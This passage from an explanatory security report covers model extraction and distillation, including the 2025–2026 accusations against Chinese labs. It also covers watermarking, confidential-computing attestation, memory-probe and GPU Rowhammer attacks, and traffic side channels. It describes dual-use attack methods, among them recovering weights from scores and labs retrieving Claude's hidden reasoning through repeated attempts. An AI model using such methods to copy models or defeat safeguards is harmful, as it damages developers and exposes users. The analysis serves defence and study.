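The target of unlearning is often vague. Developers of language models usually want to remove a topic, such as how to make a biological weapon, rather than a list of records. No exact boundary separates that topic from ordinary virology, so even if they retrained the model, someone would have to decide which documents to leave out. Rando and colleagues also cite evidence that unlearning can damage a model's other abilities and sometimes makes privacy leaks worse.

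A differentially private model needs less unlearning because its behaviour barely depends on any one record. This helps when a single patient withdraws their data, but not much when a whole hospital does.

Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that the final weights alone can't prove, even in principle, which data a developer used, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. If so, a patient who wants proof of deletion would need evidence about the training run itself, such as a record of the training data signed by trusted hardware.

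## Copying a model through its answers

The clinic's rival has only a customer's access, and it wants the model rather than the patients' data. Stealing the weights from the machine that stores them would give it a perfect copy, but an attacker who works only from the model's answers usually gets less than that. How much less depends on the attacker's goal.

### What counts as a copy

The most ambitious attacker wants the model's exact parameters. Others may settle for a copy that gives the same answer as the original on every input, or for one that performs the task about as well. In 2020 Jagielski and colleagues called agreement with the original "fidelity" and performance on the task "accuracy".

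Suppose the clinic's model and the rival's copy each read 98% of scans correctly. If they make their mistakes on different scans, they disagree on 4% of scans. The rival can still sell its copy, but the disagreement matters more to a patient who wants to use a copy to prepare an altered scan, because that copy should fail where the original fails.

| Goal | How to measure success | Access needed |
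|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | Distance from the true weights | Precise scores, and a free choice of inputs |
| Fidelity | Share of inputs on which the two models agree | Answers on many inputs, including unusual ones; scores help |
| Similar quality | Results on the task | Ordinary answers to useful questions |

Building a copy of similar quality is the easiest goal, because the attacker may be able to train it on saved conversations between the model and its ordinary users instead of querying the model.

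Copying a model through its answers is hard to distinguish from normal practice. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The computation is the same when the teacher belongs to a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as covert, industrial in scale and unauthorised, none of which describes the training method.

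### Recovering parameters from scores

In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied models from two commercial prediction services, Amazon's and BigML's. Some of these were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability $p$. Undoing the last step gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

The attacker knows $x$ and sees $p$, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with $n$ inputs has $n+1$ unknowns, which $n+1$ suitable queries determine, or 785 queries for a 784-pixel image. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and a little over a minute. Tramèr and colleagues also tested the obvious defense of returning only labels, and found that extraction still worked but needed many more queries.

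Deep networks are harder to copy because their equations aren't linear. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters, using about three million queries and very precise outputs. Commercial language models have billions of parameters, and the best-known result on them recovers a single layer.

That result is by Carlini and colleagues, from 2024. A language model's last step multiplies a list $h$ of $d$ internal numbers by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token, which gives the scores

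$$z = Wh$$

A model might have 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand internal numbers. The list of scores is long, then, but it can vary in only $d$ independent ways. In a toy model with five tokens and $d = 2$, anyone who has seen two independent lists of scores can write every later list as a combination of them. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals $d$, the hidden dimension. (Services report probabilities, which hide a constant shared by the whole list, but this changes the count by at most one.)

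The same lists reveal $W$, though only up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Wh = (WA^{-1})(Ah)$$

so a model with the matrix $WA^{-1}$ and internal numbers $Ah$ would give identical answers. No number of queries can tell the two apart.

Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, and they estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost less than $2,000.

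OpenAI's service reported only a few tokens' probabilities, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens and see how those probabilities changed. An attacker could combine the two features to work out the full list of scores. After Carlini and colleagues notified the companies, OpenAI stopped these adjustments from affecting the reported probabilities, and Google also changed its interface.

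A competitor can learn something about a model's size from its hidden dimension, but can't run the model with only its last layer. Since then, the companies' complaints have been about distillation.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. That month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

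In September Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers for some of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

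It gave no totals for the other two. It alleged that SenseTime had bought logged conversations from data vendors, and that MiniMax had set up a shell company that resold access to American models in order to collect the traffic.

These totals count exchanges, not training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as their own. Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training, but some of its 23 million may not have been used for that purpose.

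The US government joined the accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign actors release models that seem as capable as American ones for much less money, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he said that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

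OpenAI was at first more cautious about K3. In July its president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

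### The replies

The accused companies have mostly not commented. The three labs named in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September.

One Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, did reply. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes him pointing out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The timing is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 on Fable from the start, but a weaker one against it having used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which needs far less data. Anthropic says that during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

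The Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry offered no evidence for that claim either.

Other critics dispute the word "stealing". Several AI experts quoted by Shen said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If they are right, a lab that trains on a competitor's answers may have broken the competitor's terms of service without stealing any intellectual property. Using fake identities and stolen payment cards, which Anthropic also alleges, would be fraud whether or not copyright covers the output.

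### What outsiders could check

Accusing a lab of distillation means claiming that certain accounts sent the queries, that the lab controlled those accounts, and that it trained a particular model on the answers. The provider can see the queries in its own logs, but it has to infer who controlled the accounts, and it can't directly observe the training, which happens on someone else's machines.

Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and reports from other companies. It matched some metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. If accurate, this is strong evidence about who was behind the accounts. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic published its conclusions without the logs. Anthropic also sells competing products and has used the campaigns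 to argue for chip export controls, a policy it already supported.

Copying is harder to attribute when many customers use the same resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Outsiders can at least compare the published claims with each other. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have had to average more than two million a day for eight weeks. This is possible, since the reported peak was nearly three million a day. Anthropic may also have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

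A bigger problem with the agencies' advisory is that some of its dates can't be right as written. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release in January. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind.

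The evidence also doesn't show that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. As a rough guide, if an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens. That is between 1% and 2% of a pre-training set of 22 trillion tokens, but a very large amount for fine-tuning. Distillation on this scale could plausibly have improved a model a great deal, but only Alibaba could measure how much its Qwen models improved as a result.

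### Limits on queries and detail

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list query limits and anomaly detection among the defences against an attacker who can send many queries. A limit per account works only if accounts are hard to get. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June accusation came from more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of at most about 26 per account per day. A busy programmer might easily send that many. At the later peak, 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million a day, or roughly 850 each. A limit of 100 a day per account would have blocked most of that peak traffic, but it would not have affected an account sending the June average.

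Identity checks make new accounts more expensive, and Anthropic now requires them when it sees signs of resale or use from unsupported countries. The developer of the clinic's model sells under contract to a few hundred hospitals and clinics, so it could more easily spot a customer with 5,000 fake accounts.

Returning less detail is very effective against parameter recovery, which depends on precise scores, and it makes high fidelity harder to achieve. It does little against distillation from ordinary text. Honest customers also lose useful information. If the developer returned only "suspicious" or "clear", the clinic would no longer see which scans were borderline.

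For language models, the most valuable detail is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because a student model can learn the intermediate steps from it. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, with the original in encrypted form. According to Anthropic, some labs still recovered the original. One lab tried over 12,000 requests, most of which failed, and then used the successful ones on a large scale. A defence that blocks nearly every attempt can still fail completely against an attacker who can easily test many requests and reuse those that work. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from editing the conversation that precedes the reasoning, a common way of exposing it.

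### Detecting suspicious use

A single distillation query usually looks harmless, so Anthropic looks for a pattern, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one skill. Such a pattern can show that somebody is using the model in bulk and hiding it. The purpose is still a guess, because a company labeling its own data or testing the model before buying it also sends many similar requests.

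The harm from a wrong guess depends on the response. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. An honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it, and at the clinic that could mean a misread scan. The agencies report that the labs check the quality of the answers they collect to spot such countermeasures.

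An attacker detected by one company can also move to another company's model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its cybersecurity safeguards and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

Monitoring by the provider can't catch a lab that buys saved conversations, because ordinary users sent the queries. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to stop than direct querying. It also limits what any defence can achieve, because answers good enough to sell can also be used to train a model, and the provider doesn't control them after the sale.

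### Proving ownership afterwards

A developer who can't prevent others from copying a model may still want to prove that they did. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, distinguish watermarks, which the developer builds into a model during training, from fingerprints, which the developer takes from a finished model. A typical watermark is a backdoor that makes the model give unusual answers to secret inputs. A fingerprint can be a set of adversarial examples that fool both the original and its copies, or signs that two models were trained on the same data.

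Suppose the developer of the clinic's model keeps 20 secret scans with randomly chosen labels. An unrelated model has an even chance of matching each one, so the probability that it matches all 20 is

$$2^{-20} \approx 0.000001$$

A copy made through queries may not match all the watermark scans, because the rival probably never sent them. If it matched only 15, the evidence would be much weaker, since an unrelated model would match at least 15 about 2% of the time. A rival can also fine-tune its copy to erase the watermark. A model that fails the test may therefore still be a copy.

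A successful test does not always show that the rival's model is a copy. The calculation is valid only if the developer fixed the scans and labels before seeing the rival's model. A dishonest developer could query the rival's model first, note its odd answers and present them as its own watermark. Depositing the secret scans with a third party in advance prevents this trick.

An accuser can still make a subtler false claim by registering adversarial examples that are likely to fool other people's models too. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu et al., 2023), such claims succeeded against independently trained models, including Amazon's image-recognition service. For the common schemes the paper studied, ruling out these claims was as hard as preventing adversarial examples from transferring between models. A judge could lower the risk by requiring secret inputs that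 a neutral party had generated at random.

Fingerprints based on shared training data can also wrongly suggest copying. If the developer and the rival bought scans from the same hospital, their models may look related even though neither company copied the other.

Text from a language model can carry a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that a reader wouldn't notice. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up traces of this preference. With access to the model's weights, they could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But people post chatbots' answers on the web, so a lab that collects web pages will train on some of them unintentionally. The traces can show that a provider's text reached the training data, but not that the lab queried the provider's model to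 get it.

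## Protecting the computation with hardware

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with them. Anyone who controls the machine can then copy the decrypted data, including a model's weights, from its memory. Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide data and code from the machine's operator while a program runs.

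### When the operator is the attacker

The attacker in this threat model is the cloud company, one of its employees, or an intruder who has taken over its systems. Any of them may control the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. They want to read customers' inputs, steal the model's weights or change its answers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a design for confidential AI services, also assumes that the attacker can replay network traffic and physically probe the memory.

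They leave out denial of service, because an operator can always switch the machine off. They also leave out side channels, as does *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that keeps each user's data separate. A service can therefore meet its stated security goals and still leak information through timing.

The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and all the software inside the TEE. Intel's SGX shields a single program, whereas Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX, but its users must trust a whole operating system. Schambach and colleagues point out that many clouds manage their virtual machines with Kubernetes, whose administrator can open a command line inside a confidential machine. Their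 design therefore gives decryption keys only to the application and turns off the functions that copy its memory.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the clinic's scan reader rents a server with a confidential processor and a confidential GPU. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The processor starts a virtual machine in encrypted memory, with a key that the operator never receives. It also computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
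2. The processor signs a report that contains this hash. Certificates link the signing key to Intel or AMD.
3. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU returns a signed report with that number and measurements of its own software. A verifier checks NVIDIA's certificates and compares the measurements with published reference values.
4. The developer's key server checks both reports. If they match its policy, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.
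5. The clinic's computer checks the reports too, and encrypts the scan so that only the attested software can read it.
6. The processor decrypts the scan inside the TEE and encrypts it again for the trip to the GPU, which runs the model.
7. The answer returns to the clinic in encrypted form.

Steps 2 and 3 are the attestation. In simplified form, each report is

$$\big(m,\; n,\; \mathrm{Sign}_k(m,n)\big), \qquad m = \mathrm{hash}(\text{software})$$

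where $n$ is the random number, which stops the operator from reusing an old report, and $k$ is the secret signing key. Anyone who learns $k$ can sign a report with any $m$ they like, including the hash of software that isn't running.

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they do. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in memory, and the hardware only controls who may read them. *CloakLM* is probably right, because the encrypted boundaries that Asad and Grunseid list and measure are all links to or between GPUs. The design avoids a серious slowdown, because a model reads its weights again for every token and would have to decrypt them each time.

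### Which attackers this stops

Confidential computing targets two of the clinic's six attackers. It stops a cloud operator from using ordinary administrator privileges to read scans and weights. It also stops a person with physical access from reading the contents of a stolen memory module, though better-equipped intruders have had more success.

A TEE does not stop the other four attackers. Altered scans and poisoned training data do the same harm inside it, and the rival firm and the curious customer use only the answers that the service is meant to give. More generally, a trusted computer can certify that a program ran on a given input, and even that the input came from a particular website, but not that the website's information was correct (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

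Hiding the weights at least denies attackers prolonged white-box access, but hiding only some of them may achieve very little. Before GPUs had TEEs, running a whole model inside a TEE could make it up to 50 times slower, so researchers shielded only the parts that seemed most sensitive. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested such schemes against attackers who could also use public pre-trained models. The attackers' copies of partly shielded models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made from a fully shielded model, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was shielded.

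A TEE doesn't separate the users of one service from each other either. In 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some people the titles of other people's conversations. Shi and colleagues reproduced a worse leak in the laboratory, using a known flaw in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same time, and both received a reply that greeted Alice. Their remedy encrypts each user's data with a separate key and tracks which user owns each part of the GPU's memory.

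A confidential server also protects only the copy of the weights that runs on it. The developer's staff, training machines and backups may hold others, and a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND lists 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights. A frontier model's size gives its owner some protection, because sending the weights takes long enough that the owner has a chance to notice the traffic. At one byte per parameter and 10 megabytes per second, a model with a trillion parameters takes about 28 hours to send, while a scan-reading model with 100 million parameters takes ten seconds.

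### What confidential computing costs

Most studies report the loss in throughput, the number of tokens that a server produces per second for all its users together. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found about twice as much on the same GPU model in Google's cloud. Results for newer GPUs vary even more:

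| Study | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Serving Llama 2 | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Serving models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Serving a model with 8 billion parameters | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Serving, well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Serving, some unadapted software or workloads | 30–40% |
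| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The extra time goes into encrypting traffic and sending commands. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In their simulation of a language model, each round of tokens needed about 181 commands. When the commands were sent separately, a round took 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. Bundling them cut the slowdown to 4%.

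A fixed overhead per command also explains why large batches help, since each command then does work for many users. Schambach and colleagues measured a 63% loss when the server handled one request at a time and a 35% loss when it handled 64. They call their own system's overhead negligible, but this is true only relative to a virtual machine and GPU already in confidential mode.

Both ends of the Blackwell range come from Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so independent measurements would be welcome. The study compared each workload with and without protection on the same machine, which makes its results more convincing. It also reports an early mistake, in which one test seemed to show a 16% loss but showed only 2% after a clean restart.

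A service that loses a share $L$ of its throughput needs $1/(1-L)$ times as many GPUs to do the same work. A 5% loss requires about 5% more GPUs, and a 63% loss requires 2.7 times as many. Wang, Waqas and Smith report their second result as 21.1% instead of 17.5% because they divided by the speed in confidential mode, so their figure is the extra capacity needed. In their tests at a fixed request rate, the first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.

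A service can sometimes avoid using a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran language models on Intel processors, where the TEE reduced throughput by less than 10% in most tests and by 12–24% when a model ran across two processors.

### Computing without trusting the hardware

Cryptography can protect a computation without a trusted chip. With homomorphic encryption, the operator computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result, which only the customer can decrypt. For example, adding the encryptions of 2 and 3 gives an encryption of 5. Additions and multiplications are enough for most of a neural network, but they are slow on encrypted data. Chrapek and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 10,000 times, at which a five-second answer would take about 14 hours. The customer also gets no proof that the operator ran the right model.

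Multi-party computation splits the data among several servers. To hide a pixel value of 200 using two servers, the clinic could pick a random number below 1,000, say 731, and send it to one server. It would send 469 to the other, because 731 + 469 = 1,200, which becomes 200 when the thousands digit is dropped. Each number is random on its own, so neither server can learn the pixel value from its share. The servers can add shares separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply, which slows the computation. In 2023, a system called PUMA needed about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. The protection also fails if enough of the servers combine their shares.

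Zero-knowledge proofs let a customer check that a provider ran the model they paid for and not a cheaper one. The provider commits to its weights in advance, then attaches a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, but whoever generates it still sees the customer's input. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Allen and colleagues warn that people in the blockchain industry often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are short but may not hide any information.

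| Method | Who can read the scan | What the clinic has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU | Only software in the TEE | The chipmakers, that software and the building's security | 1–63% lower throughput |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody but the clinic | The operator to run the right model | Up to 10,000 times slower |
| Multi-party computation | Nobody, unless servers collude | The servers to keep their shares apart | About 5 minutes per token (2023) |
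| Zero-knowledge proof | The operator | The operator to keep the scan private | Up to 15 minutes per proof (2024) |

These figures come from different models and years, so they give only rough orders of magnitude. The gap is still large enough to support Chrapek and colleagues' conclusion that TEEs are currently the only practical choice for large language models. A small classifier with a few thousand inputs a day is a better candidate for cryptography.

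### Private services in use

The best-known private AI services for consumers use hardware protection. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. In 2025 Meta introduced Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp summarise messages without Meta reading them. Google introduced Private AI Compute the same year, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Businesses can also rent confidential GPUs from cloud companies and run their own models on them, as Wang, Waqas and Smith did.

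Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so its customers still have to trust one company. The public log makes cheating harder, because outside researchers can inspect the software and a secret change for one user would leave a trace. This protects users well against a dishonest employee, but less well against a decision by the company itself.

### A memory probe for under $1,000

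Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, summarise an attack they disclosed in October 2025. They built a device that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Its second-hand parts cost under $1,000, whereas earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team used the device to extract an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They also extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on a current AMD server.

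With Intel's key they could forge reports for any software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. This worked without breaking the GPU's own security, because the customer relied on the processor's report to confirm the connection between the processor and the GPU, and that report could now be forged. At the clinic, every check in the seven steps would succeed, and the operator could still read every scan.

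The weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel has indicated that a software update can't change this on current processors.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD and Intel both replied that such attacks fall outside what their products are meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves a similar earlier statement unchanged.

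This position is defensible. An attacker would have to get the device past the guards of a large data centre, attach it to the right server and collect the results unnoticed, which a remote administrator can't do. When the attack became public, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory.

But the operator is supposed to be the attacker, and the operator has physical access to the hardware. Excluding physical attacks also undermines attestation for other operators' customers. An attestation report proves that a genuine chip signed it, but usually not where the chip is, so someone who extracts a key from a server at home can impersonate a protected machine to any customer who accepts all genuine chips.

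*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the big cloud companies on this point. The essay is by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. For virtual machines with Intel's or AMD's protection, Google provided no signed statement that a machine was in one of its data centres. Microsoft did, but customers couldn't verify the layer of Microsoft software underneath their own. Amazon's Nitro system openly makes Amazon the root of trust. The essay concludes that customers of all three still have to trust the operator.

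Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying a machine's location, or accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings. Both measures would stop the impersonator with a server at home, but they make the cloud company responsible for protecting the hardware from the company itself. The manufacturers' reply is therefore good enough for a clinic that rents from a large cloud company and worries about a dishonest administrator, but not for a customer who distrusts the company or who rents from an unknown host because the attestation looks right.

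The boundary of the threat model isn't fixed either. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack as outside the company's threat model, but AMD provides updates against it anyway. Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that worked every time. In it, a malicious cloud host, the kind of attacker these products are designed to stop, used only software to read and change the memory of AMD's confidential machines and to forge their attestation reports.

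### Bit flips in GPU memory

An ordinary customer can sometimes damage a model without reading anything. Heavy use of some memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been studied in ordinary computers for more than a decade.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a discrete GPU. It found eight on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. The attacker shares the GPU with the victim and has no special privileges. One flip in each of five image classifiers reduced their average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, slightly worse than guessing among the 1,000 classes.

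One bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. The classifiers kept each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent $e$, so that the size of the weight is

$$2^{\,e-15} \times \Big(1+\frac{f}{1024}\Big)$$

with the fraction $f$ in ten other bits. The highest bit of the exponent counts for 16. Changing it from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, which turns 0.01 into about 655. A single weight of that size can drown out everything else in its layer.

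These are the most damaging results from 50 attempts on each model, with each attempt affecting a different weight. Flips in the fraction lowered average accuracy only from 71.26% to 71.24%. Lin and colleagues also note that confidential computing blocks this particular attack because it gives each customer's virtual machine a whole GPU.

In April 2026, three further attacks went beyond corrupting data, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The most powerful, GPUBreach, let an ordinary program on the GPU take full control of the host computer. An attacker with that control can read the weights and inputs of other programs on the machine, so a customer can gain the same access as the operator. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) explains that the other two, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is disabled.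 GPUBreach works even when it is enabled. Google paid GPUBreach's discoverers $600, which heise online's *GPUBreach* interprets as a sign that the company isn't very worried, since serious flaws in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then produced far more flips, and compared their counts with those in the earlier papers:

| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte |
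|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times more flips than GPUHammer compares results from two different GPUs, the A5000 and the A6000. On the A6000 alone, the figure is about 7,200 times more than GPUHammer and 150 times more than GDDRHammer.

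### What error correction can't fix

NVIDIA's main advice against these attacks is to switch on error-correcting memory. According to Lin and colleagues, the A6000 appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the GPU correct one flipped bit per block and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the wrong bit and continue with corrupted data. On the A6000, error correction slowed machine learning programs by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

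Whether this is enough depends on how often two flips land in the same block. If $F$ flips fall at random among $N$ blocks, the expected number of blocks with two is about

$$\frac{F^2}{2N}$$

GPUHammer caused eight flips across about 34 million blocks, so the chance of two landing in the same block was about one in a million. On the A5000, GPUThor caused about 94,000 flips in 17 million blocks, and the same calculation predicts around 265 pairs. Lin and colleagues found 306 pairs and two triples. Error correction worked well against the first attacks because flips were rare, but doubling the number of flips roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

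They then tested an A6000 with error correction switched on. It suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. They estimate that a cloud server under such an attack would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. They also gained full control of the host computer, which nobody had done before by attacking a GPU with error correction.

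GPUThor worked on four GPUs, all workstation models of one generation. It caused no bit flips on the newer cards of the same memory type that Lin and colleagues tested, or on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, such as the H100, H200 and B200. So nobody has shown that this attack works on the hardware behind the large AI services. The researchers think future work could extend it to newer GPUs. The jump from 16 flips to 114,488 in about a year is a good reason not to rely on the negative results. Stronger error-correcting codes would help, as would memory that counts how often a program uses each row. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

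### Timing, memory traffic and message size

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but not when a program accesses it or which locations it reads and writes. If a program looks up each word of a text in a table, the locations it reads depend on the words. TDXRay and SNPeek are research tools that let a malicious host trace these access patterns in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft recovered a model's weights by observing how encrypted memory changed. *PAGE404* (2026) reports two new side channels in NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a chip that automatically moves data between processor and GPU memory.

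In its notices on *TDXRay* and *SNPeek*, AMD calls these side channels known and out of scope. For TDXRay, it recommends constant-time code, whose running time and memory use don't depend on secrets. Programmers routinely write short cryptographic functions this way, but it is much harder for a language model service, which handles texts of different lengths and combines several users' requests to save time. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables some of the tools an attacker would want, namely precise timers and performance tracing on the GPU.

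Other leaks are visible to people who have no access to the machine. Many services store computations from recent prompts to speed up replies to prompts with the same beginning. If customers share this store, one customer can infer from a fast reply that another recently sent the same text. In 2025 Gu and colleagues found signs of such sharing at seven providers, including OpenAI. Keeping a separate store for each customer fixes the problem, but the service then has to repeat some computations.

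Message size can reveal the clinic's answers. Common encryption methods preserve the length of a message, so an encrypted "suspicious" is five bytes longer than an encrypted "clear". Anyone watching the clinic's internet connection could tell which patients had worrying scans. The developer can prevent this by padding both answers to the same length.

Chatbots are harder to fix because they often send each token as soon as it is ready, which reveals the length of almost every word. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that an eavesdropper could use these lengths to accurately reconstruct 29% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 55%. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, which recognised conversations about a chosen sensitive topic from the size and timing of encrypted messages. Several providers have since added random padding. Sending tokens in groups also helps,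 because the eavesdropper learns only each group's total length, but the reply arrives less smoothly.

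## How one defence changes the other risks

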